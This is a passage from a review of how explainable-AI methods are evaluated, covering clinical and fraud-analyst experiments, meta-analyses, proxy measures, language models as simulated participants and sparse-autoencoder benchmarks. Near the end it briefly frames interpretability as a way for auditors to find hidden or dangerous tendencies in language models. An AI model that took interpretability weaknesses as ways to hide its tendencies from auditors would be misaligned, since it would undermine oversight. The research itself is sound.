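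*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that most influenced the prediction. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant and amounts to about seven more correct answers out of 875. The surgeons worked under the three conditions in that order, so the gain could also come from practice. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered (16%) as having a low risk of bias, and one of those eight tested people who weren't clinicians.

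In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), participants classified photographs of faces as showing one of five genetic conditions or as "unaffected". They answered first without help, then again with support from the AI. One group saw the AI's predictions and probabilities, while the other also saw saliency maps and a score for each region of the face. Participants found the support useful, especially when it matched their own reasoning, but it had little effect on their diagnoses. People who value an explanation because it agrees with them are responding to its plausibility, and they may find it least useful when they are wrong and it could correct them.

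All of these experiments used stored cases with known answers, which makes scoring possible and protects patients and customers. But people may take more or less care when a decision has consequences. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) calls for prospective studies, which follow new patients as they arrive. It proposes comparing predictions shown alone, with an explanation, and with both an explanation and a statement of uncertainty, and recording every case in which a doctor overrides the AI.

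### What the pooled results say about explanations

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined results from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. The papers describe 106 experiments, which gave 370 effect sizes (measured differences), since one experiment can contribute several.

Hedges' *g* measures each difference as the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better on its own, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23). People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with. In one experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another experiment with the same design,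 on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should give the subject less emphasis. Their data can't support such a strong recommendation, because they compared experiments that had explanations with experiments that didn't, and these also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Those differences could easily hide a modest benefit. The participants also ranged from doctors to students and online workers, so the result isn't specific to professionals.

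Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, made the more relevant comparison by pooling experiments (7,706 participants in total) that randomly gave some people an AI's output alone and others the same kind of output with an explanation. Explanations improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is ten percentage points, that is a gain of about one point.

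Even this estimate may be too high, because the effect was smaller in studies with a lower risk of bias. It was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference, with estimates of 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

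By the same measure, the heatmaps improved the factory workers' performance by about one standard deviation, more than ten times Haag's average. A gain that far above the average may reflect an unusually suitable task, so other factories may not see a similar one. Haag's average covers only classification accuracy, so it leaves out the time that explanations added to the fraud analysts' work. It also excludes experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, as the fraud analysts did.

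Explanations may work well under some conditions even if their average effect is small, and feedback may be one of those conditions. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. They again compared each human–AI combination with the better of the person and the AI alone. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse (*g* = −0.31, 95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both, it tended to do better, but the estimate is based on only 24 effect sizes and is uncertain (*g* = 0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

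Berger and colleagues think that explanations help mainly if people can use feedback to learn when to rely on the AI. The idea fits the fraud analysts' comment about the feedback they receive at work. It remains a hypothesis because none of the experiments varied only feedback. A third fraud study could test it by varying both whether analysts see explanations and whether they find out the outcome of each order. It could then measure regret only on later orders, after the analysts have had time to learn.

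## Whether cheap evaluations predict expensive ones

Experiments like the fraud studies need professionals and real cases, so most researchers rely on a proxy, such as a fidelity score, a simulation task or a questionnaire. A proxy is useful only if the explanations that do well on it also help people with their real task.

### What it takes to validate a proxy

To validate a proxy, researchers score the same explanation methods on both the proxy and the outcome that matters. They can then compare the order of the methods and the sizes of the differences between them.

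Effect sizes matter because two tests can rank methods in the same order and still support different decisions. Suppose method A raises people's accuracy by 15 points in a simulation task and method B raises it by 5, but in real work A raises it by 1 point and B by half a point. The simulation task ranked the methods correctly, but a company that expected a gain of 15 points might not have paid for a gain of 1 point.

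Researchers usually compare orders with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + d₂² + … + d_n²) / [n(n² − 1)]

where *n* is the number of methods and each *d* is the difference between a method's two ranks. Suppose a proxy ranks five methods A, B, C, D, E and people do best with B, followed by A, C, D and E. Two methods are one place out, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

With only five methods, that level of agreement could still be due to chance. Five methods can be ordered in 120 ways, and five of those orders agree with the proxy at least this well: the identical order and the four that swap one pair of neighbours. Chance alone would therefore produce such agreement with probability 5/120 = 0.04, or 10/120 = 0.08 if equally strong disagreement also counts. On that two-sided count, only perfect agreement (2/120 = 0.02) passes the usual 5% test, and with four methods even perfect agreement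 fails. With ten methods a correlation of 0.65 is enough, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.03 to 0.91, so the proxy could be nearly useless or excellent.

Most published comparisons cover two to six methods, so they can reveal a proxy that predicts human results very badly but can't establish that one predicts them well in general. A low correlation is also hard to interpret when few people tested each method, because noise in the human results biases the correlation toward zero.

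### Formal scores and human performance

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether heatmaps that score well also help people judge an image classifier. They showed 320 laypeople photographs with the classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants saw only this information. Others also saw either a heatmap from one of two leading attribution methods, GradCAM or Extremal Perturbation, or three training photographs with the same label.

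The formal scores measured how well each heatmap matched a box that people had drawn around the object, so they measure plausibility. For GradCAM on everyday images, these scores had a correlation of 0.15 to 0.22 with people's accuracy. For GradCAM on dog breeds, and for Extremal Perturbation on both kinds of image, the correlation was between −0.12 and 0.07.

These correlations compare individual images, not methods, and they are probably too low because accuracy was measured so coarsely for each image. About 32 people used each method on each set of images, and each person judged 30 of the 450 photographs, so about two people saw any given heatmap. Accuracy for one image was therefore almost always 0%, 50% or 100%. The researchers also calculated the correlations only for images the classifier had labelled correctly, so the results don't show whether a well-placed heatmap helps people catch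 the classifier's errors.

Another of their comparisons is stronger evidence against box-matching scores. One group saw heatmaps from a program that finds the most prominent object in a photograph and uses no information about the classifier. Their accuracy on everyday images was 72.1%, compared with 72.6% for GradCAM. Evidently, a heatmap can mark the right object, and help people about as much as a real explanation, without containing any information about the model.

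The experiment also showed that the human ranking depends on the mix of test cases. A third of the test images were correctly labelled, a third wrongly labelled, and a third contained small alterations designed to fool the classifier. On this mixture of dog photographs, people who saw similar training images were less accurate than people who saw only the confidence score (57.2% against 61.7%). When the researchers dropped the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs, similar images gave the best result, 82.9%, so a proxy that predicted one of these rankings would have failed to predict the other.

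*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used a forward simulation task to compare six attribution methods. Its 1,150 online participants studied 15 images with the model's labels and heatmaps, in three rounds of five. After each round, they predicted the model's labels for seven new images without heatmaps. A method's utility is the accuracy of participants who studied its heatmaps divided by that of people who studied the images without heatmaps, so a utility of 1.2 means the heatmaps made people 20% more accurate.

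They used three scenarios. One model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. Another sorted leaves into two plant families by details that laypeople don't know. The third often confused two species of fox.

| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
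| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The researchers then scored the same methods for fidelity with a deletion measure. The scores had a weak and possibly negative correlation with utility. Some of the methods that helped people least had among the best fidelity scores, so a developer who chose by this score would have chosen badly. Deletion scores depend on what replaces the deleted pixels, so another replacement might have given a different result. Six methods are also too few to rule out a moderate positive correlation.

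The human results also differ between scenarios. Based on the figures in the table, the rank correlation between the first two scenarios is about −0.1. Saliency tied for last in the husky scenario and for first in the leaf scenario. Testing people on one dataset therefore did not predict which method would help them on another, even though the task was the same.

The best predictor of utility was how different the highlighted regions looked between the two classes. A heatmap shows which regions of an image the model used, but not which features within them. That is enough when the heatmaps highlight snow behind one animal and grass behind the other, but it doesn't help when both highlight a fox's ears. Colin and colleagues looked for this pattern after seeing the results and had only three scenarios, so it needs a new test.

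### Why fidelity can matter and still predict little

These results seem to conflict with the experiment by Baer and colleagues, in which less accurate heatmaps made people worse at predicting the AI, but that experiment changed only the heatmaps' accuracy. Real methods also differ in how blurred, detailed or familiar their heatmaps look, and those differences can outweigh a modest difference in fidelity. Fidelity can therefore be necessary for a useful explanation without being a good way to choose among several roughly faithful ones.

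The scores are another obstacle because they don't all measure the same thing. *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, compared how measures ranked explanation methods. Five fidelity measures agreed closely, but two others showed no correlation with the rest. Two uncorrelated measures can't both have a correlation above 0.71 with human performance, because the squares of their correlations with it can't add up to more than 1. A finding that "fidelity" does or doesn't predict usefulness therefore applies only to the measure the researchers used.

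*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* tested whether combining several measures of counterfactual explanations predicts human ratings better than single measures do. Single measures correlated weakly with the ratings, and the correlations varied between datasets. Statistical models that combined measures explained the ratings little better, and often became worse as the researchers added measures. The study tested only ratings, so a measure that failed to predict what people like could still predict how well they make decisions.

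### Simulation tasks, ratings and decisions

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) made the most direct comparison between a simplified task and a real decision. They ran two online experiments with the same 24 photographs of meals and the same simulated AI, which judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of each meal's nutrients. The AI was wrong about six of the meals.

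In the simulation experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer from its explanation. In the decision experiment, 102 people judged the meals themselves. Eighteen of them had no AI, 19 saw only its recommendations, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations. For half of the meals, everyone who received explanations saw four photographs of similar meals, and for the other half they saw a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

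| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Making the decision** | | |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

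People who predicted the AI's output trusted and preferred the similar meals, while people who made decisions with its help trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. Ratings from the simulation task therefore did not predict which explanation people would prefer when making decisions. Ratings from the decision task did not predict performance either, because people preferred the lists but caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with them.

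The simulation scores predicted the results of the decision task better than the paper's title suggests. They showed no difference between the two types of explanation, and neither did overall accuracy, which works out at about 74% with similar meals and 73% with ingredient lists. But the scores did not reflect the 15-point difference in how often people overruled a wrong recommendation. Similarly, in the apartment-price experiments, the people who could best predict the transparent model were worse at correcting its largest error.

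Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the tasks differ in how much attention they demand. People have to study an AI's explanations to predict what it will do, but when judging a meal they can skip the explanations and accept the recommendation. In a small follow-up that fits this idea, 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred explanations that showed similar meals, as people had in the simulation task. Talking through each decision may have made them study the explanations more closely.

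The researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and report the same main results, but give no figures. The repetition makes a chance finding less likely. However, the comparison covers only two types of explanation, and each person saw only three wrong recommendations with each. The participants were online workers judging photographs, and they had nothing at stake in the meals.

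*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) argues that almost any explanation, good or bad, will raise satisfaction when the alternative is no explanation, which would make ratings an especially poor proxy in that comparison. In the meal experiment, people who received explanations reported more trust (3.56 against 3.17), but they also made more correct decisions (74% against 68%). Ratings and performance diverged when researchers compared two explanations, which is the comparison a developer makes when choosing between them.

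### Training an algorithm to do the participant's task

A newer type of proxy replaces the participants with software. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, introduced SimEvals, which measure how much useful information an explanation contains for a particular task. The procedure has three steps:

1. The researcher collects many examples of exactly what a participant would see, such as an applicant's details, the model's output and a SHAP explanation, together with the correct answer to the participant's question.
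2. The researcher trains an algorithm to give that answer. This corresponds to the practice round in an experiment with people.
3. The researcher measures the algorithm's accuracy on new examples, then repeats the procedure for every other explanation and for no explanation.

A SimEval is closer to the user's problem than a fidelity score, because the researcher defines the correct answer by the task. One task was to say whether raising a given feature would raise the model's output. SHAP is little help with this. For example, the income of the bank's refused applicant has a contribution of −5 because it is below average, but earning more would still raise her score. LIME's weights directly estimate the effect of a change.

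In another task, participants had to say whether a model's training data contained an error. The researchers had replaced the ages of some high earners with the average age. For each task, they trained algorithms and recruited 80 people online, 20 for each type of information. The table gives the algorithm's accuracy with the most data. A GAM is a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, so its explanations are easy to plot.

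| Task | Information | Algorithm | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of raising a feature | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Error in the data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The algorithm identified three explanations as very informative: LIME for the first task, and SHAP and GAM for the second. Of the six explanations, only those three helped people significantly. That is a good record for a cheap test, although it comes from only two tasks.

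The algorithm was much less useful for predicting finer differences. In the first task it ranked SHAP second and no explanation last, while people did worst with SHAP and second best with no explanation. The rank correlation is only 0.2. This is not a serious failure, because people were close to guessing in all three conditions below LIME, but it shows that small differences between the algorithm's scores did not predict how people would do. The size of LIME's benefit also differed, at 39 points of accuracy for the algorithm and 21 for people.

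Chen and colleagues also reproduced Hase and Bansal's result that LIME helped students predict the outputs of a personal income model more than Anchor did. This adds less support because the students' results had wide margins of error.

### SimEvals and the fraud analysts

In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared SimEvals with professional analysts, using orders from the second fraud study. They trained one algorithm for each type of explanation on 1,000 orders, tested it on the 500 that the analysts had seen with that explanation, and calculated the share of possible revenue lost.

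| Information | Fraud model alone | SimEval | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 13.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| Score and LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 11.6% |

Neither the algorithms nor the analysts did significantly better with any explanation than with the score alone. Martin and colleagues count this as agreement, but it is weak evidence, because two experiments too small to detect an effect will usually both show no significant difference.

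They also note that LIME came last for both the algorithms and the analysts. This may be because LIME's orders were harder. Each explanation method had a different set of orders, and the fraud model alone, without explanations, also did worst on LIME's set. A fairer comparison would use the same orders for every method and show each method to different analysts.

Martin and colleagues then checked whether the algorithms could predict individual decisions. They measured how often an algorithm gave a higher risk to an order that an analyst judged fraudulent than to one that the analyst approved. Chance would give 50%. The figure was 68% to 73% for the SimEvals and 70% to 73% for the fraud model's own score, so training an algorithm on the explanations did not improve predictions of what an analyst would do.

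SimEvals can still help researchers find designs worth testing. When the researchers removed the order details and left only the score and the explanation, the algorithm did almost as well with TreeInterpreter (7.2% against 7.1%) but much worse with LIME (15.2% against 10.3%). Analysts might therefore work faster from a short list of features than from all 112. But interviews suggested that analysts look at everything when they approve a legitimate order, so the shorter display might not suit them.

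*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* concludes that SimEvals can't yet replace people because they leave out influences such as cognitive biases. The algorithm in a SimEval processes every number, isn't affected by fatigue and starts training without preconceptions about fraud. These differences also make a good result less informative than a bad one. If an algorithm can't find the answer in an explanation after a thousand examples, people probably can't either, unless they have relevant knowledge that the algorithm lacks or the researcher chose an unsuitable algorithm. But people may overlook or misunderstand an answer that the algorithm finds.

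### Language models as stand-ins for people

Researchers have started to use language models as simulated participants, because a model can read an explanation and answer questions about it without special training. But in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in questions to give them very different meanings, and found that language models' answers differed notably from people's. This was true even of CENTAUR, a model trained on the results of psychological experiments. They recommend checking a language model against people for every new application.

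Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, make the most ambitious case for these stand-ins. They begin by defining a measure for each purpose an explanation might have:

- **Model improvement:** how good the AI is after a developer has used the explanation to change it.
- **Knowledge extraction:** how well a person does alone after learning from the explanation.
- **Reliance:** how well the person and the AI do together.
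- **Recommended action:** the benefit of the advice, counted only for people who would follow it.
- **Engagement:** how much people use the system.

These measures apply equally to people and to language models, and they are better than counting features or changed inputs. If advice would get an applicant a loan worth $1,000 to her, but only one in ten applicants would follow it, its average value is $100. Easier advice worth $500 that half would follow has an average value of $250.

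Kenny and colleagues expect a language model to reproduce the order of people's scores, but not the scores themselves. They compare this to a pair of badly calibrated thermometers that can still show which of two rooms is warmer. Suppose people rate two explanations 5.0 and 4.5 on average. If a language model rates the first 1.0 too high and the second 1.2 too high, its ratings are 6.0 and 5.7, and the order stays the same. If it rates the second 1.8 too high, the order reverses. The order always stays the same when the model's two errors differ by less than the two human averages do. Researchers can't check this without human data, and the order is most likely to reverse when the explanations are nearly equal, which is when a developer most needs help.

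One study tested 14 language models on versions of five earlier experiments and compared their results with the published human results. It recruited no new participants. The average rank correlations were 0.76 for engagement, 0.71 for knowledge extraction, 0.67 for reliance, 0.57 for model improvement and 0.51 for recommended action.

These averages are encouraging but easy to overrate. The tests of knowledge extraction, reliance and model improvement had only three conditions each, which allows six possible orders. A random order would be identical to the human one a sixth of the time and correlate positively with it half the time. The 14 models also learned from much of the same text, so their agreement isn't 14 separate pieces of evidence.

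The confidence intervals also leave out uncertainty about the order of the human scores, which they treat as fixed. In the original experiment on knowledge extraction, people scored 63.6% with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones and 59.0% with neither. A repeat with new participants could easily produce a different order.

The result for recommended action shows that language models are less likely to follow advice that requires larger changes. This matches the general pattern in a Japanese experiment with different loan applications, but it isn't a direct comparison of people with language models. For reliance, Kenny and colleagues based their main result on a task about income. They moved a second task, about people's professions, to an appendix because the language models were already so accurate on it that explanations had little room to help. That is a sensible reason,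 but the method still failed on one of the two tasks they tried.

The engagement test is the most convincing. It had six conditions, including one with no explanation, and 13 of the 14 models clearly agreed with people about which explanations would make them want to see a film. But it measured stated intention, which is a rating. Individual models' results also varied by purpose. Claude 4.8 Opus matched the human order perfectly for knowledge extraction and reliance but had a correlation of −0.5 with it for model improvement, so a language model that does well for one purpose can't be assumed to do well for another.

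### Simulated developers, managers and end users

In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate explanations from the viewpoints of different stakeholders. They told GPT-5.4 in two or three sentences to act as a machine-learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user with no technical background. The model then rated explanations from five methods on eight qualities, such as clarity, faithfulness and actionability, on a scale from 1 to 7. This produced 17,252 evaluation records.

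The assigned role accounted for about 71% of the variation in ratings of simplicity and 47% for actionability, and the simulated end user generally gave the lowest ratings. This shows that the language model responds to the description of a role, but not whether real managers and end users would differ in the same way.

To check the simulated ratings, Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues asked 48 people to rate six explanations of one prediction about whether a telephone customer would leave. The main comparison used the four text-only explanations. Each had an average rating for each of eight qualities, which gave 32 pairs of human and simulated ratings with a correlation of 0.69.

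That figure is a poor measure of whether the language model can choose the better explanation. Suppose people give two explanations 6 and 5 for clarity, and 3 and 2 for actionability. A language model gives them 5 and 6 for clarity, and 2 and 3 for actionability. It ranks the wrong explanation higher on both criteria, but the Spearman correlation across all four pairs of ratings is 0.6, because the model, like the people, rates both explanations higher for clarity than for actionability.

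Calculating a separate correlation for each quality avoids this problem. The correlations were 1.0 for simplicity and transparency, 0.39 for clarity, 0.20 for trust calibration and −0.89 for actionability. None of these is reliable, because they are based on only four explanations. But the strongest disagreement was on actionability, which is probably the quality that matters most to a manager who has to act on a prediction.

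The ratings of faithfulness are doubtful for another reason. The language model couldn't run the predictive model to see what it relied on, but the researchers told it which method had produced each explanation, so it may have repeated what people have written about SHAP and LIME. Hiding the method's name would be a simple way to test this. The language model's ratings had almost no correlation with a deletion-based measure of fidelity (−0.13), although they correlated with measures of stability (0.66 to 0.75).

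### Which explanation helps whom

For its human check, *XAI-Arena* compared ratings averaged across all 48 participants with an average across the four simulated roles. This couldn't test the individual roles, because a proxy may predict the average person's ratings well and still be wrong about every group.

Suppose operators make 60% of their decisions correctly with explanation A and 75% with explanation B, while engineers make 80% correctly with A and 70% with B. With equal numbers of operators and engineers, the averages are 70% for A and 72.5% for B. An evaluator relying on a simulation that reproduced both averages exactly would choose B for everybody, and the engineers' accuracy would be ten percentage points lower than with A.

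To validate simulated roles, researchers would have to recruit people who hold those roles and check whether the simulation reproduces the differences between groups. In this example, B is 15 points better than A for operators and 10 points worse for engineers, a contrast of 25 points. A useful simulation would have to produce a contrast of similar size in the same direction. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues did not make this comparison, and Kenny and colleagues state that repeated answers from one language model don't reproduce the differences between people.

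The few comparisons of individual results, rather than averages, are discouraging. SimEvals predicted individual fraud decisions no better than the fraud score did, and the language model in Hong and Roth's experiment often made different predictions from individual people.

Nguyen and colleagues offer a little evidence about a different shortcut, using laypeople in place of experts. They repeated their experiment on everyday images with 11 machine learning researchers. The six who saw similar training images were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw GradCAM heatmaps were right 68.0% of the time. Laypeople had also done better with the similar images. But with only two explanations, experts and laypeople would rank them the same way half the time by chance, and these experts knew about heatmaps rather than the objects in the photographs.

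### Replacing, rejecting and ranking

None of these studies supports replacing tests on people. The proxies failed most clearly on questions that matter in real use, such as whether people overrule a wrong recommendation and which group an explanation helps. SimEvals and the two language-model methods were all proposed as additions to human experiments.

The evidence is better for using tests without people to reject bad explanations before an experiment. The less accurate heatmaps that Baer and colleagues tested were almost useless to people, and the SimEvals correctly identified all three explanations that didn't help. The safest grounds for rejection are failures that would make an explanation useless to anyone, such as doing no better than a random explanation or giving a trained algorithm no advantage at the task. A low ranking isn't enough, because in the experiments by Colin and colleagues,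 rejecting the methods with the worst deletion scores could have removed some that helped people most.

Ranking the remaining candidates works only when the differences are large. In the experiments that Kenny and colleagues re-used, language models were more likely to order two conditions as people did when the gap between the human averages was wide (a correlation of 0.54 across 26 comparisons). Chen and colleagues warn that small differences between SimEvals may not carry over to people. Taking more samples doesn't solve this, because a stable order can still differ from the human one. About 100 answers from a language model were enough to recover 93% of the pairwise orders that the same model gave with all its data.

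A team that uses a proxy to choose which explanations to test on people should include at least one that scored low on the proxy. If it tests only the highest-scoring explanations, it won't find out whether a low-scoring one would have done better with people.

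## Evaluating explanations of language models' internals

The inputs of a language model are *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and a single token means less to a reader than income or missed payments mean to a loan officer. A score for each token seldom explains why the model wrote what it did, so many researchers try to explain the activity inside the model instead. The main users of these explanations are other researchers and safety auditors, who check whether a model has dangerous or hidden tendencies. The three levels of evaluation still apply: a formula can score how well an explanation fits the model's activity, people can read and judge the explanation, and auditors can use it to search for a hidden tendency.

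### Sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number usually has no clear meaning because it responds to several unrelated concepts. One hypothesis is that the model represents more concepts than there are numbers in the list by giving each concept its own pattern across the whole list, with only a few patterns present at once.

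A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small neural network that tries to recover those patterns. It turns the activations x into a longer list h, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the activations from h. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic version:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

training error = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of h)

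ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training determines the weights W and b. The first part of the error penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity in h, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of h is called a feature, which here means a pattern inside the model rather than an input such as income.

In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) applied an SAE to a model that sorts news articles by topic. The model had 768 activations per token, and the SAE had 6,144 features, of which only eight could be active at once. One feature was active on sports statistics, although nobody had specified that concept in training. A person or another language model has to label each feature by reading the passages in which it is active. The explanation can therefore fail if the features don't match the model's real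 concepts or if the labels describe the features badly.

### Reconstruction and sparsity

Developers usually compare SAEs by how accurately they rebuild the activations with a given number of active features. One measure of accuracy is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the average. Another is *loss recovered*. The evaluator runs the language model with the reconstruction in place of the real activations and records its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Then

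loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the reconstruction raises it to 2.5, and replacing the activations with zeros raises it to 12. The loss recovered is 9.5/10, or 95%, even though a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 can be a large drop in ability. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually made a model predict as badly as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. In the discussion that followed, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality".

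The penalty on active features can also make features harder to understand. Text about pigs should activate both a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature. An SAE can activate one fewer feature on this text by learning "mammal except pig" instead of "mammal". This improves its sparsity score without worsening its reconstruction, but an auditor who uses the second feature to find text about mammals will miss text about pigs. Karvonen and colleagues call this *feature absorption*. The exceptions are often less regular than in this example. A feature for words that start with S might be inactive on an arbitrary 5% of them.

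Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) tested whether good reconstruction means that an SAE has found the right patterns. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known patterns, with about 20 present at a time and some far more common than others. Four types of SAE reached an explained variance of 0.71, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the patterns, and the fourth recovered 43%. The SAEs found the common patterns and missed nearly all the rare ones, which is a serious weakness for an auditor looking for rare behaviour.

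### Scoring labels automatically

SAEs can have tens of thousands of features, far too many for people to label and check. Researchers use language models for both jobs. Karvonen and colleagues do it in four steps:

1. They collect passages in which a feature is active, favouring those with the strongest activity, and mark the tokens that activate it.
2. A language model reads the passages and writes a label.
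3. A second language model receives the label and 14 unmarked passages in random order. Four come from text that activates the feature, and ten are random.
4. The second model predicts which passages activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions.

This is forward simulation with a language model as the participant and one feature as the thing to predict.

The balance of active and inactive passages affects what a score means. Most features are inactive in most text, so a judge that always answered "inactive" would get about ten of SAEBench's 14 passages right, or 71%. Korznikov and colleagues used 50 active and 50 inactive passages for each feature, so the same judge would have scored 50%. A score of 0.85 is therefore much more impressive in their test than in SAEBench.

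Random passages also make the test too easy for vague labels. If the feature for sports statistics were labelled "sport", the judge would still do well, because few random passages are about sport. Testing the label on sports articles without statistics would expose the mistake. A label can also be too narrow, fitting only the passages with the strongest activity. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on the method, checked for this problem by rescoring the labels on random passages alone, and concluded that its high scores did not come only from the strongest examples.

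A more basic problem is that labels can score well even when the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, the label scores and reconstruction scores were similar to those for trained models. A random network still receives real text, so its activity probably reflects which words are present. A label such as "the word 'bank'" can therefore predict that activity correctly while describing only the text, not anything the model has learned. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring how abstract features are and routinely comparing results with those from random models.

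Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the language model and made parts of the SAE random. In their most successful version, each feature's pattern had to stay close to a random starting pattern throughout training. The labels for its features scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for a normal SAE's. They conclude that current measures aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

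The comparison is less damning than it sounds, because "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. A pattern that meets this threshold can still have a similarity of 0.6 with an unrelated pattern, whereas two random patterns in this model would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The SAE could therefore still learn a lot. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the patterns completely, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58. When they fixed the encoder, which determines when each feature is active, only about 30% of the features had label scores above 0.7. Label scores detect severe damage to an SAE but are a poor guide to smaller differences.

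### Whether better scores carry over to tasks

Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 SAEs of seven types on eight measures, some of which resemble practical tasks. One tests whether switching off features can remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology without harming its other knowledge. *Spurious correlation removal* starts with a classifier that predicts people's professions partly from their gender, and measures how much this bias falls when the evaluator switches off the features linked to gender. RAVEL tests whether editing features can change the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, without changing its answer that Parisians speak French.

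Better reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on these tasks. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow concepts together, reconstructed activations slightly less well than the leading types but did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. Larger SAEs had better reconstruction and label scores, but most types separated concepts less well as they grew. Simpler methods also outperformed SAEs on several tasks.

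Some of this disagreement may come from the task measures. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the suite's measures, including one added after the suite was published. Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, now advises against using two of them, spurious correlation removal and a related test called targeted probe perturbation. When the evaluator switched off 500 features, both scores fell as the SAE trained, as if training made it worse. On artificial data with known patterns, spurious correlation removal could correlate negatively with an SAE's true quality. Karvonen and colleagues mainly reported results for 20 features, where the problem is milder. Even with ten features, though, the score fell during training for two of the four SAEs that Chanin tracked.

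Developers also tend to compare SAEs that differ only slightly, and most measures can't separate them. Chanin trained four variants of one type of SAE, each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 scores clearly distinguished the variants. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, and the label score was not one of the seven. On several measures, a different variant scored best from each starting point. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 for very different SAEs but only 0.08 for these similar ones.

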